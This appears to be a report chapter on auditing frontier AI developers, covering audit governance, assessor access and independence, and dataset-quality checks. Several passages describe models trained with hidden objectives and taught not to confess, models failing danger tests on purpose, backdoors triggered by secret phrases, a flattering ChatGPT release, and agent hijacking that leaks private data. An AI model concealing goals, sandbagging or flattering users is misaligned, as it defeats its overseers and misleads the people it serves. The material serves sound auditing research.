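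A company can staff internal audit with its own team, an outside firm or a mixture of the two. In-house auditors know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may not trust them. A firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and has to receive sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists while keeping the most sensitive files with internal staff. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit team to a mixed one and then to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024, so a young company can start auditing before it is able to hire a whole department.

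Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so a company may want to recruit auditors from its own technical teams. They could then be auditing controls they recently helped to design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period, during which new auditors do not audit their former work. This may not be enough, because an engineer whose filter is still running two years later still has a reason to want it to pass. It would be safer to bar auditors from checking anything they built that is still in use.

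Internal auditors normally expect to see whatever they need. At a frontier company that could include the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who got hold of those could do enormous damage. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and policies
- procedural, such as written instructions and system documentation
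- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, code and weights

For the claim about deleted chats, the first two kinds would show that the company intends to delete them and has a sensible procedure. Auditors would need the other kinds to find out whether it actually deletes them. To reduce the security risk, the company could give auditors access for a limited time, monitor their sessions or have them work in a "clean room", a controlled environment for handling sensitive material. If the company still won't let them see the technical evidence, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

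The head of audit would propose a plan for the coming year, get the board's approval and report back to it. Annual audits are normal elsewhere, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three between audits. They suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent or automated checks for whatever changes fastest, and special reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. More audits would interrupt the safety staff more often, because they have to answer the auditors' questions.

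### Who can delay a release

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior management can approve or reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before advising on release. The process that Raji and colleagues described similarly ends with management working from written reports.

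OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adds that the company will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. A later auditor can check the written reasons, but OpenAI itself decides what level of risk is acceptable.

The advisory group resembles a second line, since it advises managers who can overrule it. The board committee has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can halt releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had used its authority to delay some. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, but it doesn't show how often the committee failed to use that power when it should have.

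A board committee also needs reliable information. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, some members reportedly felt he had withheld important facts from them. Schuett cautions that many details remain unknown and that an internal audit team might not have changed the outcome.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 requires the company to publish Risk Reports explaining why it does or does not believe that the benefits of its models justify the risks. According to Anthropic's record of changes, since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as giving veto points to the chief science officer, the chief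 executive, the board and the trust when capabilities advance greatly.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but the change makes an internal auditor's job harder, because it is easier to tell whether a company has broken a promise to pause than whether its argument for carrying on is strong enough.

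Both companies wrote these policies for the most serious harms. OpenAI, for example, defines them using thresholds close to those in the Illinois law. OpenAI also has a security and privacy programme that protects training and customer data from unauthorised access, but a secure database can still contain medical records that the company should never have collected. Someone also needs the authority to delay a release because of improperly collected data. The internal teams and board committees that both companies promised in the September accord could have this authority, if the companies give them a wider remit than the accord requires.

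### How internal checks fail

Schuett notes that people in other industries commonly complain that internal auditors arrive too late. A typical sign is that the auditors first hear about a product after the company has announced its launch date, and all their recommendations are for the next version. By then, removing medical records from the training data may mean retraining the model. Risk staff should therefore approve the data before training starts, and internal audit should check that they do.

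Managers can also narrow an audit's scope so much that it finds little. One warning sign is a report that cites many policies but no logs or interviews. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors had to examine actual operations to discover that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. The board, rather than the managers under review, should approve any cut to the scope, and the auditors should list in their report what they left out.

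An audit finding is useless if nobody has to act on it, so each one needs a named manager and a deadline. The auditors should test the repair themselves before they close the case. If a problem turns up in two consecutive audits, probably nobody is responsible for fixing it. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before hackers broke into it in 2017. But according to investigations that Gomez and colleagues cite, the hackers got in through vulnerabilities that the company knew about and had not patched.

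Pressure to approve is the hardest of these problems to fix. Schuett argues that pausing would cost a frontier developer so much that its staff have strong incentives to judge the safeguards adequate, perhaps without realising it. In 2025 OpenAI released an overly flattering ChatGPT model even though some of its own testers had felt that something was off. Outsiders rarely see this pressure, but insiders may notice that the pass mark changed after the results came in, or that a sceptical colleague is no longer invited to meetings.

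A company can make this harder by fixing its release criteria before testing and requiring managers to explain any exception to the board in writing. The board should also control the pay and dismissal of the head of audit. Schuett proposes that internal auditors sit in when staff discuss test results, and act as a contact for whistleblowers who fear retaliation from their managers. But he warns that management can win over the auditors too. An employee with bad news would then have no one independent to tell inside the company, except perhaps a board member.

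## Arranging an outside assessment: access and independence

Before an outside assessment begins, the parties agree on what the assessor may see, how long the work will last, who pays and who can read the results. These terms largely determine what the assessor can find. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of large AI developers, says such assessments may confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. An assessor who gets four days with a chatbot can do little of this for a claim about medical records or deleted chats.

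### What each kind of access can reveal

With black-box access, an assessor can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access can also show, for example, the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access also lets the assessor fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see how its behaviour changes.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate kind of access, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor who has all of a model's weights may still not know which websites the company copied for training data. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff.

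Each row of this table gives examples of what one kind of access could reveal and the kinds above it would probably miss:

| Access | Dataset fault | Privacy problem | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model answers badly in Welsh because its training data had little Welsh text | The model recites a private person's address | The model explains how to break into a hospital's network |
| Grey-box | Test questions leaked into the training data, so the model finds their exact wording unusually probable | The model finds a patient's letter suspiciously probable but never repeats it | The model's written reasoning shows that it is failing a danger test on purpose |
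| White-box | Someone planted data that makes the model misbehave when it sees a secret phrase | The model has learned to withhold personal details, but fine-tuning brings them out | Knowledge about weapons returns after fine-tuning on a few examples |
| Documents, data and staff | The raw files contain mislabelled scans | The company collected medical records that the model never learned to repeat | Engineers admit that they skip a safety check before urgent releases |

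An assessor with the right access may still miss any of these. Casper and colleagues say that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, so a white-box search could miss a secret phrase too.

Assessors should accept no less than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends this minimum because it gives concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves, independent of its documentation. But with only this access, an assessor can't distinguish a model that hasn't memorized an address from one whose output filter removes it. If the company later changed the filter, the second model could output the address.

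The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" are too loose to use in a contract. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as grey-box information, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it sometimes comes with black-box access. It is safer to list every item the assessor will receive.

Charnock and colleagues also propose a meaning for "appropriate" access, which the European code of practice calls for but does not define. They suggest three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Assessors would need grey-box access and substantial information for a model with much greater capabilities than the last one. For a step-change, they might need white-box access and comprehensive information.

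### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on an audit's access, time and methods. Audits at the first two levels can detect mistakes and sloppiness, while the upper two are meant to catch companies trying to deceive their auditors.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it could catch or miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
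| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its reasoning and word probabilities; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Catches glaring problems; misses concealment and staff who ignore written policy | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; subsets of training data; decision and incident records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Catches negligence and cherry-picked results; misses problems outside the samples and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
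| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Catches most concealment; misses collusion and tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several teams | Checking hardware, rewarding whistleblowers, trying to cheat the verification itself | Catches deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs; misses completely new tricks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

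Auditors see samples of training data only at AAL-2 and above. At AAL-1, the company supplies statements about how it trained the model, and the auditor mostly accepts them without checking. So a favourable AAL-1 report gives customers almost no extra reason to believe that the training data contains no medical records.

An AAL-2 audit might not settle that claim either, because the auditors assume that the parts they sample are representative, and patient photographs may be too rare to turn up in a modest sample. It would be better to negotiate a targeted search of the whole dataset, even if the rest of the audit is at AAL-2.

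Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A developer that wants an outside check of one claim about deleted chats doesn't need to pay for a full audit at any of these levels, because the auditor needs access to the company's servers and backups but not its models.

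The levels are a proposal, and the entries on what each could catch are based on its design. Nobody had carried out an audit at either of the top two levels when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so there was no record of how often such an audit would expose a deception.

### Experiments with hidden faults

Several leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. That access will help only if it lets the evaluators find faults. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model and asking evaluators to find it.

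In 2025, Anthropic had four teams with different access search a model for a hidden objective, and three found it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). This is good evidence that auditors can sometimes discover an objective that a developer has hidden. It is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%.

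Four teams are also too few to show which kind of access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. Teams also differ in skill and luck. Training data could lead auditors straight to the source of a hidden objective, but measuring how much it helps would require many teams and many models, with only some teams given the data.

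Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*, but with an AI agent in place of human auditors. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret opposition to AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had up to ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was correct.

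With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, where it might produce information that it leaves out of its replies to users. White-box tools, which do use the model's internals, helped with some models but did worse than the best black-box tools. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

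White-box access may still be worth having. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes neglected a tool or guessed wrong despite good evidence, so human experts might have used the same tools better. None of the tools let the agent see training data. But the results suggest that a company shouldn't get much credit for granting white-box access unless the assessors can show what they did with it.

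The best tool's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. It succeeded more than 80% of the time with models trained on documents, but most of the improvement disappeared with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In a real audit, the assessor isn't told which kind of model they have.

The background material that an assessor receives can also affect the findings. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes tests of Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers gave Petri different resources, such as transcripts from a related test or just the abstract of a paper about the test, and found that its results could vary with what it was given. Two assessors could therefore use the same tool on the same model and reach different conclusions because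 the company gave one of them more background material.

### Scope, time and methods

A company can get a favourable report by asking the assessor a narrow question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. For the claim about medical records, the agreement should name every dataset the company used, including any it bought or added late in training. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

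Outside assessors often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies can unintentionally waste much of that time. Brundage and colleagues describe tight query limits, bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that change the model halfway through and invalidate earlier results. A good agreement would keep the model version unchanged during the assessment and count the assessors' time only from when their access works.

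The assessors should choose their own tests and decide in advance what would count as a failure. They should also keep the questions from the company, which could otherwise train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding distinctive "canary" data among the questions, so that assessors can later check whether a model has learned the questions.

Sometimes repeating a test is impractical. Before releasing its gpt-oss model, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the infrastructure to do this, so the company asked for outside reviews of its methods and results instead. It changed part of the process in response and explained why it rejected other suggestions. A review like this can expose a badly designed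 test, but the reviewers still depend on the company to run the test honestly.

### The right to publish

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. They also class unreleased models' outputs, the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the grounds on which it may refuse approval. Several evaluators have published reports after such a review, but outsiders can't tell what OpenAI refused or what assessors left out to get approval.

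More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations asked for stronger terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and direct contact with the company's board. The company could delay publication for a limited time to remove material, but only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations that would get work from embedding, though the conditions would require those organisations to give up any other significant business with the companies.

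A company should be able to correct factual errors in an assessment, since an assessor might misread a log or overlook a second filter. Brundage and colleagues propose allowing corrections at set points and recording the company's objections, so that readers can see how the auditors answered them. Arbitrators would settle any remaining disputes. An assessor can also check the company's redactions. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

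### Payment and other ties

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, with money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. Even assessors paid a fixed fee can hope for another contract. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors would struggle to stay below those limits because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

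Selling other services to the same client makes the problem worse. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, and audited work it had helped design. Desai warns of the same conflict in AI, where a firm might help design a company's safety controls and then evaluate them. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require a cooling-off period for people who move between the company and the audit firm.

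Some evaluators have ties that have little to do with fees. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such an evaluator might search hard for biological weapons risks and pay less attention to medical records. It would be difficult to staff the field with people who have no views on AI, so the Forum's signatories want companies to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements.

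Most of the money for AI assessment today comes from philanthropy and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers. A levy of 0.2% on a company with annual revenue of $500 million would raise $1 million, roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit.

A pool would help most if someone other than the company also chose the auditor. If the company chose, an audit firm could still win work by being lenient, even though the pool paid it. With public funding, a government could cut an assessor's budget or push for a convenient result. Insurers have good reason to measure risk accurately, but mainly the risks they cover, which may not include harm to patients' privacy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and don't recommend any one of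 them, but for AAL-3 they insist that someone other than the company pays.

When lives or many people's privacy depend on a claim, pooled funding with an independently selected assessor looks better than payment by the company. For a routine check that a customer could repeat, payment by the company with full disclosure is probably good enough.

### Protecting researchers nobody hired

Uninvited researchers have no contract to protect them. A company's terms of service may forbid the tests that would expose a fault, so a researcher who tries to extract personal data from a chatbot could lose their account or be sued. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are promises or laws that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, researchers would have to report problems responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information.

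Companies can make such promises without waiting for a law, and they can also pay for reports of faults. OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts, for example, ways to hijack someone's AI agent and make it leak their private information, if the attack works at least half the time. A bounty is narrower than a safe harbour because it rewards certain discoveries and may neither reward nor protect someone who investigates a different problem. A company's promise can't stop other people from suing, such as patients whose records a careless researcher publishes.

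Hired assessors may also need legal protection. An audit firm is usually much smaller than its client and could avoid the riskiest systems for fear of being sued over an honest finding. Brundage and colleagues want any such protection to be narrow, so that victims can still hold someone responsible.

### Keeping secrets during an assessment

Deeper access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Assessors who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

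The simplest safeguard is to bring assessors to the company's offices and let them work on its computers. Nuclear inspectors already examine facilities on site. The company still has to trust the assessors not to repeat what they learn, though it can reduce the risk with background checks and confidentiality agreements. The assessors have to trust that the computers hold the real model and the complete data, and that nobody is recording their tests.

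The company could also run the assessors' searches itself. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which assessors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the company to run on the real ones. Assessors could write a search for hospital letterheads without seeing a patient's letter, which would also simplify the legal question of sharing personal data. But the company would learn what they were looking for and could leave out an embarrassing folder. Assessors could ask it to add some invented medical records to the data before the search. If the search missed them, something would be wrong, but finding them wouldn't prove that the search covered every folder.

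Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the company's staff. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that processes data without exposing it to the computer's operators. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software called PySyft with enclaves on Nvidia chips, so that neither side had to show the other its secrets. They have tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides must trust the chip's maker and the software, and the assessor still needs evidence that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

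Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A company might one day use one to prove that a particular filter ran on every file in a dataset. Such a proof wouldn't show that the filter recognised every medical record or that the company had declared all its files. The method is currently too slow for the largest models.

### Finding qualified assessors

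Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people at specialised nonprofits and government institutes worked full time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, calls third-party evaluators crucial, but demand may grow faster than governments and nonprofits can train them. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

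Few people have all the skills an audit needs. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records. One lead auditor could coordinate specialists from several organisations and take responsibility for the result.

Accreditation would help customers recognise competent assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity or information security. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead. This would let audit firms recruit academics and graduate students, who already have many of the necessary skills. California's registry of auditors could give such qualifications legal weight, but registration doesn't prove that an auditor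 can find a hidden fault in a model.

Strict entry rules could also make the shortage worse and protect established firms from competition. An oversight body could reduce those risks by testing auditors' work as well as their credentials. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. The body could also give applicants a model or dataset with planted faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their agent, and count how many faults each applicant finds.

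## Checking the quality of a dataset

A dataset can be good enough for one use and too poor for another. A million photographs of Texan roads might suit a driver-assistance system sold in Texas, but the same system could be dangerous in Mumbai, because the photographs would show few rickshaws or monsoon floods. Anyone checking a dataset needs to know what the system is for and how many faults its users could tolerate.

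A developer's staff can search the full dataset and compare it with their own logs. An outside assessor may have only a random sample, a public dataset that the developer says it used, or the finished model. This is roughly what an outsider can do with each:

| Check | With a random sample | With a whole public dataset | With the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Trace each record to its source | Trace any record and see which websites supplied most | Almost nothing |
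| Duplicates | Very little, unless the company searches the rest of the data for copies | Count them | Notice passages that the model repeats word for word |
| Labels | Ask experts to label the records again | The same, and look for similar records with conflicting labels | Notice consistent mistakes without learning their cause |
| Coverage | Count common groups but miss rare ones | Count every group that the records identify | Compare error rates on new test cases |
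| Leaked test questions | Very little | Search for the questions | Ask for details that the model could only have memorised |
| Unlawful content | Find it only if it is common | Compare every file with lists of known material | Very little, and some tests would themselves be illegal |
| Planted data | Almost nothing | Search for odd phrases that unrelated documents share | Guess at the secret phrase |

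### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act sets criteria for the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) quotes the main ones from Article 10. The data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant to each system's purpose and representative enough of the cases it will handle. Developers must also remove errors and fill gaps "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's *Article 10* page summarises this as a duty to use error-free data, which is stricter than the law and impossible for a large dataset. According to a passage in *AI Act Documents*, the duty also covers labels, the answers that people attach to training examples.

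The Act's *Article 10* also requires developers to look for and counter biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. They must identify any gaps in the data that would stop them from complying, and work out how to fill those gaps.

The law gives no numbers for any of this. One developer might decide that it can't get below 2% wrong labels, and another might stop at 10%. An auditor would have to ask how each company chose its limit and what it would cost to lower it. The Act's harmonised standards could narrow the range, but most of them are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

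In the meantime, developers can use ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning whose main parts came out in 2024 and 2025. One part defines measures that a checker can calculate, such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Others describe how an organisation should manage data quality, from planning a dataset to retiring it, and what its leaders should oversee. Verma and colleagues blame some of the difficulty of auditing AI on a lack of standard measures for datasets, which the series should help with. Each organisation still chooses which measures matter and what result is good enough, so a customer learns little from a claim to follow ISO/IEC 5259 without seeing the targets and results. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the series also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

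Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover the training data of most chatbots. A customer who cares about that data would have to put similar criteria in the contract.

### How many records to read

Nobody can read five billion records, so both internal and external checkers rely on samples. If a share p of the records is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the checker needs an n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is 5%. When p is small, that n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

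| Frequency of the fault | Random records needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The size of the dataset hardly affects these numbers if it is much larger than the sample. A checker who reads 299 random records and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the dataset is faulty, whether it holds a million records or a trillion. But 1% of a trillion records is ten billion, so the same result could be reassuring about label errors but useless for ruling out that the dataset contains medical records.

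The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every fault. A tired reader who notices only half of them needs to read twice as many records, and someone who has never seen a pathology report might miss every fault even after reading three million records.

When a fault is rare, it is usually better to narrow the search before sampling. In the earlier example, 5,000 of five billion images were patient photographs. If a checker can use website names and image software to pick out five million images that include nearly all of those photographs, the rate among them is about one in 1,000, and a sample of 2,995 is enough. The checker should also check a sample of the remaining images, in case the software misses many patient photographs.

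A company might remove embarrassing records before giving an outside assessor a sample of its dataset. To help the assessor detect this, the company can first provide a hash of the full dataset. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The assessor then chooses record numbers at random. If the company deletes a record after that, the dataset no longer matches the hash. The hash can't reveal a record that the company left out from the start.

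### Provenance and duplicates

Provenance is a sensible first check because every later check goes faster when the checker knows where a record came from. An insider can keep a log of each file's source, collection date, licence or other terms, fingerprint, and any changes staff made later. To test the log, the insider picks random records from the dataset and looks for them in the log, which exposes files that nobody recorded. The insider then picks random entries from the log and looks for them in the dataset, which exposes files that somebody lost or removed without saying so. Accountants check stock in both directions for the same reasons.

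An outside assessor with a sample of the dataset can do the first half of this check, but should also visit the sources because the log may be wrong. For example, a batch of text might be logged as coming from a government website under an open licence when a contractor copied it from a newspaper. If the assessor picks 299 records at random and successfully traces all of them, probably fewer than 1% of the records in the dataset have a false or missing history.

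Many developers will struggle to pass even this modest test. Verma and colleagues write that people in the industry see documenting data as slow and optional, partly because developers often work on several projects at once. The paper also mentions inaccurate and poorly checked labels, especially in datasets bought from vendors. A company that buys data could make payment conditional on receiving the vendor's log, since a log is very hard to reconstruct later.

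Exact duplicates are the easiest fault for an insider to find. Software calculates a fingerprint for every file and lists the files whose fingerprints match. Near-duplicates, such as two copies of a news story with different advertisements, take more work to find. The usual approach is to cut each document into short overlapping runs of words and compare how many runs two documents share. The insider must decide how much overlap counts as duplication, and should read some pairs above and below that threshold, because standard legal notices can make otherwise different documents look similar.

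An assessor who looks for duplicates only within a small random sample of a dataset will miss most of them. Suppose a dataset has a million documents and 50,000 of them appear exactly twice, so extra copies make up 5% of the total. If the assessor receives a random 1% of the documents, the chance of getting both copies of a given pair is only one in 10,000. The sample of 10,000 documents will contain about five complete pairs, so extra copies will seem to make up 0.05% of the data. An honest assessor could therefore confirm a developer's claim that duplicates make up less than 1% of its training text when the true figure is 5%. To avoid this error, the assessor can ask the developer to search the whole dataset for copies of each document in the sample.

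### Label accuracy

To check labels, an insider takes a random sample and asks at least two qualified people to label it again without seeing the original labels. If 20 of 400 labels turn out to be wrong, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between about 3% and 8%. The insider can look for more errors by training a model on part of the data and checking the remaining records where the model gives a different label with high confidence. These records aren't a random sample, so their error rate can't be used to estimate the rate in the rest of the dataset.

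Outsiders can do the same with a sample, and may do it better if they bring specialists the company lacks. They should ask how the company treated cases on which the experts disagreed. A scan that two radiologists read differently may have no correct label, and a company that discards such scans will have a cleaner dataset that no longer reflects the mix of scans radiologists read in a hospital.

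Wrong labels in test data can be more misleading than wrong labels in training data, because they distort the score that people rely on. Take, for example, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks describes a problem in a real open-source program. The model writes a fix, and a set of hidden tests, which serve as the labels, checks whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 from an older set, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks.

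OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many faults had survived this review. The company had at least six software engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

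The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. A strong model often failed these tasks, so they are the most likely to have tests that reject correct answers. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, about 16%, had serious faults, but it doesn't estimate how many of the other 362 do. It was also less likely to find tests so weak that they accept wrong answers, since models tend to pass those tasks. OpenAI had some interest in the result, because faulty tests offer an excuse for its models' failures. But the tasks are public, so a rival or an academic can repeat the audit.

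The 2024 reviewers were not obviously careless. They had to imagine every correct way of fixing a program, while the 2026 reviewers could look at tasks that a capable model had tried and failed dozens of times. An internal team could check its own test data the same way, by sending experts the questions on which its best model is repeatedly marked wrong.

### Coverage of people and cases

Coverage is the check that depends most on where a company will sell its product. An internal reviewer lists the people and situations that the system will meet, then counts how many records the dataset has for each. The reviewer also needs to count combinations, because a face-matching dataset might contain plenty of women and people over 70 but hardly any women over 70.

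The test data needs enough people from each group to measure how well the system works for them. If 0.5% of 10,000 random test photographs show women over 70, the developer has only 50 photographs of them. Even if the system makes no errors on those 50, its true error rate for this group could be almost 6%, because no errors in n trials means an error rate probably no higher than 3/n. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 photographs of women over 70 and no errors. It should collect them deliberately, because a random sample would need 60,000 photographs to include that many.

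A developer can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but European law restricts the use of information about people's race, health or religion. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. The developer must protect the data, limit its re-use and delete it after correcting the bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the exception now extends beyond high-risk systems. Since the exception covers companies that develop or deploy AI, an outside researcher would probably need to work on behalf of one of them or find another legal basis.

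Outsiders can check coverage well with access only to the model. They can test it on their own photographs of older women and compare the error rates, and a customer can do the same before signing a contract. They won't learn whether the cause of a high error rate is missing data, poor labels or something else in the training. The company's staff can find that out once they know there is a problem, so this check works best when outsiders run the tests and staff look for the cause.

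### Leaked test questions

Test questions can enter training data without anyone cheating. People discuss public tests online, and a developer that copies large parts of the web will copy those discussions too. An insider can search the training data for long runs of words from each question and answer, then either remove the matches or drop the question from the test. This search finds copies but can miss translations and paraphrases.

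OpenAI tested whether tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had leaked into models' training data, without seeing its rivals' data. GPT-5 questioned three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the correct fix for each task and had 15 turns to get details from the other model. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task after receiving only its identification number. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers in its questions.

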